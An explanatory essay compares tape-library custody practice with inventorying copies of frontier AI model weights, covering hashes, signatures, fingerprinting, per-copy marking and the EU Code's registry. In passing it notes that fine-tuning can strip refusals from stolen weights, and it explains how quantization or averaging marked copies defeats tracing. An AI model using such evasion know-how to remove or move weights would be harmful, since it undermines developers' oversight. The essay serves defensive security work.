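# Tape Library Custody and Inventory as a Model for Auditing Who Holds Frontier AI Model Weights

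## Tape libraries, model weights and the comparison between them

A tape library was the room where a computer centre kept its data on reels of magnetic tape. In the 1960s and 1970s a firm or agency typically held its payroll, stock records and customer accounts this way, and staff could not run a job if they could not find the reel it needed. Centres therefore developed routines to track where each reel was, who had taken it and whether any were missing. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, now have a related problem. Their most expensive work produces a set of files, the model weights, and anyone who holds a copy can run the model. How much the tape routines can help identify who holds a copy depends on how closely a weight file resembles a reel.

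### One job through the computer centre

A weekly payroll run in the mid-1970s was a batch job, meaning that the program worked through prepared input from start to finish with nobody typing at it. It needed last week's master file, which held every employee's pay record and filled one or more reels. It also needed a tape of the week's changes and a tape to write on. Someone took a list of these volumes (physical units of tape) into the library, pulled them from the racks and loaded them onto a cart, which went to the machine room.

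There the program asked for its tapes. At Columbia University's computer centre, such a request put a message on the operator's console. The operator found the tape, mounted it on a free drive and replied to the message to give the user access, according to Columbia's computing history. A removable ring on the reel determined whether the drive could write on the tape or only read it. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, the operator put the ring in if the mount request called for one, unless the reel had a "NO RING" sticker, according to CERN's *140Mb 9-track tape*. Under that practice, the old payroll master would be mounted without a ring and the output tape with one.

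The program read the old master and the changes and wrote a complete new master. The operator took the tapes down, and they went back to the library racks on the cart. The new master would be the input for the next week's run. The centre kept the last few masters in case someone found a mistake and had to run the job again. Once a master was too old to be useful, its reel became a scratch tape, which could be overwritten.

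### The librarian, the operator and the software

The tape librarian stored the reels, issued them, took them back and kept the record of them. Operators ran the machine, which meant answering the console, mounting and dismounting tapes, and dealing with errors. Even careful operators sometimes mounted the wrong tape, mounted the reels of a long file out of order, or overwrote data the centre meant to keep. The librarian also wrote the procedures meant to prevent these mistakes.

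Centres divided the two jobs differently. A 1973 film, summarized in Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular The Computer Center of 1973* (2023), shows one person finding the tape and putting it on a counter, and an operator loading it from there. Columbia employed a librarian, but the operator fetched the reel. Operators at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked from lists of upcoming requests and usually pulled tapes from the vault in advance, according to computer-history.info's *Early Archival Storage at LLNL*. Livermore's users asked for tapes by number and had to remember for themselves which files were on which tape, so the centre knew much more about its reels than about their contents. Tapes with only a few files were easier to keep track of, and the vault filled up with thousands of tapes that were at least 95 percent empty as a result.

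Tape management software closed part of that gap. IBM's mainframe operating system could catalogue files on tape, but cataloguing was optional, so centres bought an extra package that intercepted every opening and closing of a tape file. The package used those events to keep a catalogue of which files were on which volume and a list of volumes ready for reuse. It also stopped jobs from overwriting live data. Many packages also printed lists of the tapes to pull for scheduled jobs and gummed labels for the reels.

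The best-selling one was UCC-1, also called TMS, from University Computing Company, a data-processing bureau that the brothers Sam and Charles Wyly founded in Dallas in 1963. IT History Society's *University Computing Corporation* (2015) describes UCC-1 as the high-priced product the firm was known for. Value Computing was selling a rival, Valu-Lib, by 1973, and Capex Corporation had another, TLMS II. Computer Associates acquired TLMS II by buying Capex in 1982, and UCC-1 by buying its maker in 1987. UCC-1 is now called CA 1 and belongs to Broadcom. Broadcom's *Management and Control* lists among CA 1's functions cycling tapes through off-site vaults, keeping a separate audit data set, and blocking intruders from the tape catalogue itself.

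The evidence on how well such controls worked in daily use is mostly anecdotal. In a 2015 exchange on a mailing list for old computers, one message described from memory a system that read the label of each mounted tape and dismounted it if the data were still current. Operators trusted the system so much that they stopped removing write rings. A contributor who signs as Chuck thought that most large mainframe systems eventually had something similar. He also remembered carrying punched cards in his shirt pocket so that he could wedge them behind a reel and trip the drive's write mechanism when the ring was missing.

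### From racks to robots

Even a small installation could have hundreds of tapes, and libraries of several thousand reels were common. CERN had about 6,000 by November 1974. By the mid-1970s, the US Census Bureau and NASA each had around a million.

Machines gradually took over the fetching. Intelligence and other national agencies paid for some of the earliest attempts, including IBM's 1360, which stored data on chips of film. IBM first delivered it in 1967 and built only six, as StorageNewsletter's *History (1987): STK 4400 Automated Tape Cartridge System* (2018) recounts. In 1974 IBM announced the 3850, which the Computer History Museum presents as an alternative to a manual reel library. Its robotic arm retrieved and replaced four-inch-long cylinders of tape, each holding 50 MB. IBM's square 3480 cartridge, introduced in 1984, replaced the round reel, and StorageTek's 4400 of 1987 was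 a robotic library for cartridges. Later robots read a barcode on every cartridge, so the machine that moved the tapes also recorded where they were. Centres kept making duplicates on purpose. When the University of Texas installed two robotic libraries in April 2008, it put them in separate data centres and wrote most important data to both, according to UT Austin's *Old mainframe hardware*.

### What weights are and why anyone would steal them

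A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding a very large number of stored values. Training adjusts those values until the outputs are good. The resulting values are the weights. Anyone who has the weights, a description of the network's structure and enough computing power can run the model.

The standard reference on protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the research organization RAND (2024). Its case for concentrating on weights rests mostly on cost. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a stolen model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). These figures are from 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones they describe, but what matters is the gap between the cost of training a model and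 the cost of running it. A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, explained to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that monitoring customers' requests no longer helps once the thief runs the model privately, and that further training can remove the refusals the developer trained in. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

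Model weights may suit inventory better than other AI secrets do, partly because they are so large. RAND puts frontier models in the terabytes. A typical 9-track reel held up to 160 MB, according to the Computer History Museum's *Magnetic tape library*, so a single terabyte would have filled 6,250 reels, slightly more than CERN owned in 1974. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a developer can isolate as discrete digital artifacts on secured servers, with research ideas, which sit in code, chat messages and people's heads. The case for inventory does not extend to models that a developer has published for download because, as RAND notes, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of those.

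### Where the copies come from

A developer never has just one copy of a model's weights. The training program regularly saves checkpoints, each a full set of the current weights, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Backups add more copies. RAND lists five environments in which a developer must protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal use, service to the public, and installation at another organization that runs the model independently.

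Research produces different versions of a model as well as copies. *Closing the AI Security Gap* urges companies to inventory the models they use internally, and it lists several kinds. "Helpful-only" versions lack trained-in safeguards and are used in safety tests. "Model organisms" are deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour. Other models are built for internal workflows and never released to customers, and some variants have looser limits for vetted security specialists. Each of these has its own weights, and the essay warns that some may never be evaluated.

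Serving a model to the public requires a copy of its weights on every group of machines that answers requests, and those machines often belong to another company. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* says that Amazon, Microsoft and Google run machines that hold the weights of Claude, Anthropic's model family. The post also expresses doubt that Anthropic could check for itself who physically approaches those machines. That doubt is an outsider's guess about contracts and security cameras, but a list covering only the developer's own buildings would miss the copies held on other companies' machines.

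Outside evaluators vary more in whether they hold weights. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the model (the trained network, including its architecture and weights) from the system (a product built with the model). An evaluator that queries the system over a network holds no weights, but one that runs the model on its own hardware holds another copy that the developer has to account for.

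### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study also supplied the scale people now use to discuss the security of model weights. It defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers a system should be able to stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 professional but opportunistic hackers. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. For each level, RAND lists example measures, which it calls benchmarks. The SL2 benchmark already includes regulating and monitoring copies of the weights across the organization's network, and RAND describes bringing all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other controls.

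Companies have adopted RAND's security levels more readily than the measures that go with them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a level for each dangerous capability, from "2+" for help with biological or cyber attacks to 4 for a model that could replace whole teams of AI researchers. But it adopts only RAND's goals, not its benchmarks, as RAND's caveats allow. According to the blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's current policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts companies' current security at roughly SL3. For the top level, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have published a first draft of requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which they hope developers can meet by 2028 or 2029. In their design, the weights sit in isolated enclaves, each inside one building, with a physical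 limit on how fast data can leave. Any larger transfer has to travel on encrypted physical media, so people would again carry weights from room to room.

### Four words that are easy to confuse

*Custody* means possessing something and being accountable for it. An operator who signs out a tape reel has custody of it and has to return it or explain where it went.

An *inventory* is a list of what exists and where it is. The barcode list in a robotic tape library is an example, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for something comparable for model weights. Even an accurate inventory may not make anyone answerable for the items on it.

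*Access control* means deciding in advance who may do what. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its measures for protecting its weights include two-party authorization, which requires a second person to approve an action before it can happen. Nevo's arithmetic shows why a company might want this. Suppose a company gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98 percent sure that each one will stay honest. If each employee's honesty is independent of the others', the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or a little over a third.

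In an *audit*, someone afterwards examines the records and the holdings to check whether they agree with each other and with the rules. For example, an examiner might pick fifty serial numbers from the tape catalogue and ask to see the reels. A log provides evidence for an audit, but no audit has taken place until someone reads it.

Access control can fail without any change in custody. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key to its models and used them outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which they could access for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights.

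### The comparison as five premises

An auditor who finds an empty slot in a tape library can look up the serial number of the reel that belongs there in the catalogue, and the name of the person who took it in the charge-out record. If that person cannot produce the reel, the centre has lost it. If every slot is full, the auditor may conclude that nobody has taken the centre's data. This last inference is the one a regulator would most like to make about model weights, and it rests on five premises.

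1. *The keeper can identify the object.* A reel has a serial number on the outside and normally again on the tape itself, so two people can be sure they mean the same reel.
2. *Moving the object leaves a record.* Somebody has to carry the reel out of the library, and the librarian writes it down at the door.
3. *A count reveals a loss.* A missing reel leaves a gap on the rack, and anyone who compares the racks with the catalogue will find it.
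4. *The record keeper is not the user.* The librarian does not run the jobs, so an operator who wants to hide a removal also has to deceive the librarian or win the librarian over.
5. *Taking the data means taking the object.* The payroll file is on the reel, and a thief who wants the file has to leave with the reel; one who could copy the file and put the reel back would pass every count.

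## Identifying a reel and identifying a set of weights

A tape library needs more than one identifier to meet the first premise, because each entry in its records joins a volume, the data on the volume and the slot where the volume sits. The volume serial identifies the physical reel or cartridge. The data set (IBM's term for a file) has its own name, such as EAST.PAYROLL.MASTER, and the slot is a numbered place on a rack. Any of these can change while the others stay the same, so checking one proves little about the other two. For example, a job may write new data on an old reel, or a clerk may put a reel back in the wrong slot.

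### What happens when a job opens a tape

Early tapes had only a sticker on the outside, so operators could check a tape's identity only by reading it. Computer makers then began recording an identifier on the tape itself as well. According to IBM's manual *Using Magnetic Tapes*, a centre normally gives a tape its permanent serial number when it first arrives. Staff put the number on the outside, and a utility program writes it into the VOL1 label, a short record at the start of the tape.

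Suppose the payroll job asks for last week's master file on volume 004417. The operator mounts a reel, and the operating system then works through these steps:

1. It reads the first record on the tape and checks that the record is 80 bytes long and begins with "VOL1".
2. It compares the serial in that record with the serial the job requested. If they differ, it rejects the tape and sends the operator another mount message.
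3. It moves the tape to the requested data set and reads the header label in front of the data.
4. It compares the data set name in the header with the name the job gave. If they differ, it stops the job.
5. It counts the blocks of data as the program reads them, and at the end compares its count with the one recorded after the data. A difference normally stops the job.

The serial check catches an operator who takes the neighbouring reel from the rack. It also catches one who mounts the reels of a long file out of order, because the system repeats the check on every reel. The name check catches cases where the operator mounts the right reel but someone has written other data on it.

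The name check can accept the wrong tape because a data set name can have up to 44 characters, but the system compares only the last 17. EAST.PAYROLL.MASTER.G0012V00 and WEST.PAYROLL.MASTER.G0012V00 would both pass as L.MASTER.G0012V00. The tape management package CA 1 prevents this by comparing all 44 characters with its own catalogue. Broadcom's *OPEN for Input* says the extra check protects against mix-ups between volumes with the same serial, and that a failure usually means someone wrote on the tape while CA 1 was not keeping track. Unisys mainframes can compare six more label fields, including the date and site of creation. Unisys' *Operating Tape Volume Security* still advises centres to keep serials unique, because tapes that share one have to run under a setting that makes the security software treat them as the same tape.

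Writing to a tape gives the operator more room for error. A job that only needs space to write usually requests no particular serial, so the operator mounts any scratch tape and the system reads the serial from it. Before writing, the system checks the old header to see whether it may overwrite the data. If the job requests a serial and the reel has a different one, the system may offer to rewrite the label with the requested serial, as long as no password or expiry date protects the tape. If the operator accepts, the wrong reel passes the check because its label now matches. IBM's tape management software blocks this relabeling.

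Some tapes have no recorded label, so the operator has to type in the serial number. When the job does not specify a particular output tape, CA 1 requires the operator to type the number twice in a row, according to CA Technologies (2011). This catches typing errors but not a misread sticker.

### What a barcode scan proves

When a robotic library scans a cartridge's barcode, the scan proves only that a label with a certain serial is in a certain slot, and nothing about the tape inside. IBM's *Volume serial number restrictions* (2014) warns that the library does not check the recorded label when a cartridge enters, so a mismatch goes unnoticed until someone mounts the tape. Software for one family of IBM libraries then rejects the volume and tells the user to remove it and label it properly, according to IBM's description of the error. With a scratch tape, the system rewrites the recorded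 serial to match the barcode label.

An inventory by barcode would count a blank cartridge as the payroll master if someone had moved the sticker. Mounting the cartridge would reveal the wrong serial number, but only reading the data would show whether it still held the payroll. An inventory can also list a serial number for an object that was never made, a mistake that helped close a nuclear weapons laboratory in 2004.

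### Two disks that never existed

The University of California ran Los Alamos National Laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. The laboratory kept some classified data on removable disks and tracked them by barcode. In 2003 a scientist there received eight barcodes for a classified conference and used six of them for presentations. He later told the Associated Press that he had shredded the other two, but he could not prove it. Nobody had made disks for those two barcodes, but their numbers stayed in the inventory.

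On 7 July 2004 an inventory failed to find the two disks. Staff began searching more than 2,000 safes and vaults, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004). A week later a laser partially blinded a student at the laboratory. The director, Peter Nanos, stopped all work with classified removable media on 15 July and nearly all other work the next day. On 23 July the energy secretary ordered every other departmental site that used such media to stop until it had counted its holdings and made named people responsible for them. Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004) reported that the laboratory suspended 19 employees over the disks.

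By mid-August news reports suggested that the disks had never existed. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico compared the inventory to a medical test with a "false positive". In January 2005 the department's inquiry also concluded that staff had recorded barcodes for disks they had never created. A separate FBI investigation supported the finding, according to NNBW's *'Missing' disks at Los Alamos never existed*.

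The inquiry did not settle who was to blame. *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, says the responsible employees later falsified inventory records to cover up the error. Two scientists disciplined by the laboratory told the Associated Press that they had followed the procedures and were scapegoats. They also said a shortage of scanners forced many employees to read barcode numbers by eye and type them in, which made errors more likely. Four people lost their jobs, one resigned under threat of dismissal and seven received reprimands, according to AFP's *US admits 'missing' disks behind Los Alamos purge never existed* (2005).

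The NNSA paid the university $2.9 million for the year out of a possible $8.7 million, which NNSA (2005) called the largest fee reduction ever imposed on a national laboratory. The penalty was for safety weaknesses as well as two stray barcodes, and the agency's head, Linton Brooks, said the safety weaknesses concerned him even more than the laboratory's control of classified material. The shutdown cost far more. The laboratory estimated $121 million and the NNSA put the upper limit at $370 million, though GAO considered neither figure accurate. Other sites reported another $13.2 million for their own stoppages.

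The count at Los Alamos found two entries with no matching disks on the shelf, but it could not show whether the disks had left or had never been there. The laboratory had a similar problem in October 2002, when workers found a barcode associated with an empty metal carrier that might once have held a hard drive. Officials said they might never know whether classified information was missing, according to Nextgov's *Los Alamos may have lost hard drive* (2003). In the 2004 case, the trouble began when the laboratory issued numbers before there were objects to put them on, whereas a tape centre that follows IBM's procedure already has the reel when it assigns the serial.

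### A hash identifies the contents, not the copy

A developer can easily avoid phantom entries by registering weights under their hash, because nobody can compute a hash until the file exists. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value, and changing any bit of the file changes that value. Two people who get the same hash from files at different sites can safely treat the contents as identical. Tape labels offered nothing as strong, since a block count reveals a missing block but not an altered one.

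A hash, however, cannot identify an individual copy the way a volume serial identifies a cartridge. If a developer puts the same weights on 200 servers, all 200 files have the same hash, and so does a 201st copy that someone made without permission. The hash is closer to a data set name, with the advantage that it comes from the data and nobody has to type it. When the University of Texas wrote the same data to two tape libraries, the two copies were on cartridges with different serials. Copies of weights have no such serial unless the developer assigns one. A useful entry for a registered copy would therefore contain the hash, a copy number, and the machine or drive that holds the file. Writing the copy number inside the weight file would change the hash, so the number has to be stored separately, and a thief can take the weights without it. The first premise therefore holds for the contents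 of a weight file but not for individual copies.

The hash also changes when the model has barely changed. Engineers often store weights at lower numerical precision, a step called quantization, so that a model takes less memory and costs less to run. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) gives the example of converting 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers. Suppose a tiny "model" multiplies each of its four inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Its largest weight is 1.27 in size and the largest 8-bit integer used is 127, so each integer step represents 0.01. With inputs of 1, 2, 3 and 1, the conversion works out as follows.

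| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit | 0.8130 | −0.2974 | 0.0512 | −1.2700 | −0.8982 |
| Stored as 8-bit integer | 81 | −30 | 5 | −127 | |
| Value used when running | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.05 | −1.27 | −0.9100 |

The output changes by about 1.3 percent. The stored weights shrink from 16 bytes to 4, plus a few bytes for the scale, so the new file has a different hash. The same conversion would shrink a model with 500 billion weights from two terabytes to half a terabyte and leave most of its abilities intact. Much smaller changes also produce a new hash, such as flipping one bit or splitting the same numbers across a different set of files.

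An auditor can use hashes to confirm that a registered copy contains what the register lists. Searching a network for known hashes is much less useful, because it would miss any copy that a thief had altered or that an engineer had quantized for legitimate reasons and forgotten to register.

### Signed models

A digital signature ties a hash to whoever vouches for it. *Sentry* (2025) describes how this works in Sigstore, a framework for signing software. The publisher computes the hash of the content and signs it with a cryptographic key. The recipient recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature. A specification called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) applies the method to a whole directory of model files, and the chipmaker NVIDIA uses it to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026).

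This is close to the label check on a tape, except that the tape system ran its check every time a job opened a labelled tape. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) points out that publishers sign models but recipients still have to arrange the checking themselves. The closest equivalent it describes to the tape system's automatic check is an add-on for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. The add-on inserts a verification step before a job starts, but only if someone has labelled the job for it.

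Every legitimate change to the weights also requires a new signature. Fine-tuning (further training on new material) may alter only some of the weights, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues for measuring and re-signing the changed part instead of verifying the entire model again. A developer could extend this to record which files derive from which by requiring the engineer who quantizes a model to sign a statement containing both the old and new hashes. The register would then link the two files even though their hashes are unrelated.

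A signature protects the recipient from a model that someone has tampered with, but it does not help a developer worried about theft, because a stolen copy of a signed model still passes verification.

### Recognising a model after it has changed

Fingerprinting is meant to recognise a model by features that survive changes that would alter its hash. Some methods compute the fingerprint from the weights or from the model's internal calculations. Others insert one, for instance by editing the model to give a particular answer to a secret prompt.

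*SELF* (2025) computes a model's fingerprint from mathematical properties of its weights and counts two models as a match if the distance between them is below 24. Six fine-tuned versions of Llama2-7B, an openly available model, were all less than 13 from the original, while two older methods missed some of them. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found the same weakness in the older methods. Its own fingerprint gave a similarity close to 1 for every fine-tuned model tested.

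Heavier changes make a model harder to identify. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies models by their internal patterns when they refuse a request. It tested 7 base models and 76 models that other people had derived from them. Fingerprint similarity fell after pruning, which removes some of the weights, and after distillation, in which a new model learns from the old one's outputs. A distilled model may contain none of the original weights, so it is debatable whether an inventory of weights should count it.

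*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) inserts a fingerprint by hiding the owner's name, in coded form, in the model's behaviour. After quantization to 8 or 4 bits, three models still returned 96 to 100 percent of the coded bits correctly, and an error-correcting code can repair the remaining errors. Fine-tuning did almost no damage. Removing weights at random did more, especially in the smallest model, but in most settings the name could still be recovered. *FPEdit* (2025) found that when a marked model is merged with a clean one, the fingerprint fades as the clean model's share grows.

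Error rates matter as much as survival. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) separates the true positive rate, the share of derived models that a test detects, from the false positive rate, the share of unrelated models that it wrongly flags. Suppose an investigator checks 10,000 public models, five of them derived from stolen weights. A false positive rate of 1 percent would produce about 100 false accusations and at most five correct ones. *FPEdit* checked whether ordinary queries could trigger its fingerprint by accident and measured a false positive rate of 0 percent on every model. This result is encouraging, but a test on a handful of models cannot rule out a rate that would produce false accusations across thousands.

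The models in these experiments were also fairly small. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* tested models with up to 8 billion weights, and *A Behavioral Fingerprint* tested models with up to 70 billion. More fundamentally, the investigator needs access to the suspect model. *SELF* requires the weights themselves, and prompt-based methods require the model's answers to prompts. A thief who runs the model privately provides neither. Fingerprinting can help a developer prove where a model came from once it has surfaced, but it will not reveal that someone has taken a copy.

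### Marking each copy

An ordinary fingerprint is the same in every copy of a model, so it can show whose model leaked but not which copy. *ZK-Trace* (2026) treats proving ownership, identifying the recipient and surviving modification as separate capabilities, and notes that tracing a recipient requires a different identifier in each copy.

Much of the research on such marks comes from federated learning, in which several organizations train one model together without pooling their data. Each can hold the full model after every training round, so any of them could leak it. *EmbTracker* (2026) sensibly requires a tracing method to identify the participant who leaked the model, and to return a negative answer if the suspect model did not come from the group.

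In the simplest form of marking, a developer sending weights to two outside evaluators might pick a secret set of weights, add 0.001 to each of them in one evaluator's copy and subtract 0.001 in the other's. Both models would behave almost identically, and a leaked file would show which evaluator received it. But if the two evaluators average their copies, the changes cancel out. *BlackCATT* (2026) tested this attack and found that plain marks identified a single leaker about as well as its own method did, but failed to identify the culprits when several participants averaged their copies. Its method, which prepares for such combinations during training, mostly held up even when the colluders took random layers from different copies instead. *BlackCATT* also warns that a participant could leak a version from an earlier round, before the marks were fully embedded. A frontier developer would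 therefore need to mark any checkpoints it hands out as well as the finished model.

False accusations are a concern here too, and the 19 suspensions at Los Alamos show how quickly an employer can act on a faulty record. *ZK-Trace* criticizes an earlier scheme, DeepMarks, for assuming that investigators can read the marks without error and for not limiting the chance of blaming an innocent recipient when there may be any number of colluders. The tests in *ZK-Trace* used a model for monitoring interference with satellite navigation, which is very different from a frontier language model.

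Judging by research systems, developers can mark copies individually. This would also restore something like the volume serial, because each marked file has slightly different contents and therefore its own hash. As long as the file isn't altered afterward, its hash would identify the copy as well as the model. But the developer could no longer confirm that two copies match just by comparing their hashes, and would need a list of which hash went to whom. That is manageable for a few evaluators and cloud companies, but much harder for thousands of servers that each need their own marked file. A mark also identifies only the intended recipient. If an intruder copies the weights from an evaluator's server, the leaked file will have the evaluator's mark, and the developer will need other records to find out who took it.

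## Recording where each copy is and who moved it

A volume serial identifies a reel but does not give its location. Tape centres therefore kept a record of where each volume was and issued advance lists of the volumes staff should move. The second premise of the comparison, that moving the object leaves a record, depends on both documents. A developer can keep the same two documents for model weights, but the tape records relied on somebody carrying the reel, which isn't necessary to move a file.

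### The fields of a tape record

CA 1 keeps a 340-byte record for each volume, and Control-M/Tape, a rival package from BMC, keeps a similar one. The table shows the fields that matter for custody, taken from Broadcom's *TMC Format and Contents* and BMC's list of volume fields.

| | CA 1 | Control-M/Tape |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Volume serial | Volume serial |
| Contents | Data set name | Number of data sets, with the names in separate records |
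| Place | Location code if the tape is out; vault slot | Location; vault slot; a status such as "out" or "vaulted" |
| Date of move | Date the tape went out | Date of the last move |
| Expected return | No field | Date |
| Last use | Job, program, tape drive, date and time | Job, date and time |
| Last change to the record | User, computer, date and time | User, date and time |
| Approval of the move | No field | No field |

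CA 1 automatically records usage details whenever a job opens or closes a tape file, according to CA Technologies' *CA 1 Tape Management Overview Guide*. It cannot detect a tape being moved by hand, so outside a robotic library the recorded location is only as accurate as the last person's report.

Neither package has a field for the person who carried the tape. The record names only the user who last changed it. If a librarian marks a tape as out on Monday and a colleague corrects its expiry date on Tuesday, the record shows only the colleague. CA 1 also writes a dated copy of the record to a separate audit data set at every update, so an investigator can still find Monday's version. That version identifies the person who typed the entry, who may not be the person who decided the tape should leave.

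### How a centre made its pull lists

Most production jobs ran on a schedule, so a centre could work out in advance which tapes it would need. CA 1's program for this is called TMSPULL. The centre writes a short entry for each job, giving the shift, the cart that will hold the tapes and the names of the data sets the job reads. For the payroll run, the entry might name EAST.PAYROLL.MASTER. TMSPULL looks the name up in the catalogue and finds that the current version is on volume 004417. It can also request scratch tapes for the output. It then prints two lists:

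- The pull list is in order of shift, cart and volume serial. CA 1 expects the library to shelve tapes by serial, so a person can walk along the racks and collect them in order.
- The setup list is in order of shift, job and volume serial, and gives each tape's place on the cart. The operator uses it to find the tapes for a particular job. It also shows the location code of any tape that is out of the library.

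Vault rules produced the other lists. A vault could be a fireproof safe in the same building or a store across town, and centres sent tapes there so that a fire would not destroy every copy. In CA 1, a rule can keep a tape in a vault according to the number of versions already there, the tape's expiry date, a fixed date, or the number of days since the tape arrived, was created or was last used. Rules can combine these criteria. The software compares the rules with its records and prints a list of the tapes due to move.

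IBM's package, DFSMSrmm, works in a similar way, and IBM recommends a check before any volume moves. Staff first run the rules and read the resulting report to make sure each volume has the right destination. After this check, the software assigns places in the vault and prints the reports that staff use to "pull and ship" the volumes.

Suppose a centre copies its payroll master every Friday and has a rule that keeps the latest three copies off site. On the fourth Friday, the software lists the new copy for collection from the library and the oldest from the vault. A driver takes the new copy to the vault and brings the oldest back, which frees its vault slot and allows the tape to be reused. A tape can also follow a longer route. In BMC's example, a volume goes to Vault A, then to Vault B, and then back to the main library, with a different stay at each. Control-M/Tape does not release the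 volume as a scratch tape until it has completed the route.

Rules can also schedule a tape's return before its next job. In an example from IBM's *z/OS V2R1.0 DFSMSrmm Managing and Using Removable Media*, the tape holding a file that a job updates once a month spends 27 days in a storeroom after each use and then returns to the robotic library. If the job ran on 1 June, the tape would be due back on 28 June, in time for the July run.

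### Charge-out and return

A librarian checks out a tape in CA 1 with the CHECKOUT command, which puts a location code in the volume's record. The vault software adds the code automatically, and a job can add it when it finishes writing a tape meant for another site. While the code is there, CA 1 rejects the tape if an operator mounts it as a scratch tape. The CHECKIN command removes the code. Unless the tape still has a vault slot, CA 1 also removes the code when a job reads the tape, since a tape on a drive must have come back.

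Tapes also went out on loan. DFSMSrmm has a field of up to eight characters for the borrower, which can hold a name, a department or an office number. IBM's example is room 201EE in building 86. BMC's record includes an expected return date, which lets the librarian ask for a tape back before anyone needs it.

The packages differ on when they change a tape's recorded location, which matters if tapes are lost on the way to the vault. CA 1's vault software enters the vault's code when it prints the lists, before anyone has handled the tapes, so its record would show the lost tapes in the vault. IBM says its BRMS package can be set to show the old location until someone verifies the move, in which case the record would show them in the library. DFSMSrmm lists a tape that has left a robotic library as in transit until someone confirms its arrival. This is the best of the three for custody, because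 a tape still listed as in transit after a week is a sign that something may have gone wrong.

Staff can defeat that warning by confirming moves without looking at the tapes. DFSMSrmm will not plan a volume's next move until they confirm the last one, which encourages them to clear the backlog. They can confirm every outstanding move at once with a single command, using an asterisk in place of the volume serial.

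### Why the list had to come before the move

A charge-out record is weak evidence that a removal was proper, since a thief with access to the system could enter one. The pull list is stronger evidence because it exists before anyone takes the tape from the rack. It authorizes particular moves for a particular job or vault run, and any other move is an exception. A librarian who finds the slot for volume 004417 empty can check the day's pull list, the vault lists and the loans. If the volume is on none of them, the librarian has reason to investigate, even before any job needs the tape.

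The software enforces this only in part. When an operator puts a cartridge into a robotic library, DFSMSrmm checks the cartridge's planned destination. If the cartridge was meant to go elsewhere, the robot ejects it. If it has no planned destination, the library accepts it and DFSMSrmm corrects the record to match. IBM also allows staff to enter a new location before or after they move a cartridge, and one command can both set a destination and confirm arrival. An unlisted move therefore stands out only if the centre requires every move to be listed.

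No centre could have done that without exceptions. When a job failed at three in the morning and needed last month's tape, the operator had to fetch it. Such a removal does no harm if the operator records it. If operators often fail to record these removals, an improper one will look like another undocumented emergency.

According to CA Technologies, a tape can fail CA 1's name check because someone wrote on it at another site without checking it out first. The centre learns that the record was bypassed only when the tape comes back.

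For weights, an approved transfer request can replace the pull list, and the storage system's log of who read which file can replace the librarian at the door. The log will usually be more complete than a librarian's records because the computer can record every read. But ordinary use also involves reading the weights, so an auditor must compare the log with a list of expected reads to tell a theft from a routine load.

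### The European registry of devices and locations

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with the security of weights in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Appendix 4.2 covers "unreleased model parameters", meaning weights that the developer has not published. Two of its points concern inventory:

1. The objective is accountability for all stored copies "across all devices and locations". The measure is a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores the weights.
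2. The objective is to prevent unauthorized copying to unmanaged devices, which are those outside the company's control. The measure is access management on every device that stores the weights, with alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device.

The registry records less than its objective calls for. It lists places, so a server that holds the finished model, a version without safeguards and forty checkpoints could appear as a single entry. The appendix does not require the registry to show who moved a copy or who approved the move. A developer could comply with the first point by keeping the equivalent of a list of racks, with no pull list or charge-out record. The alerts in the second point need not trigger when someone copies the weights from a closely guarded server to an ordinary one that the company also manages.

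The Code is, in its drafting chairs' words, "a voluntary tool" for complying with the EU's AI Act. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements, which are binding and include adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. These requirements took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

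The rules are meant to apply to few companies. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

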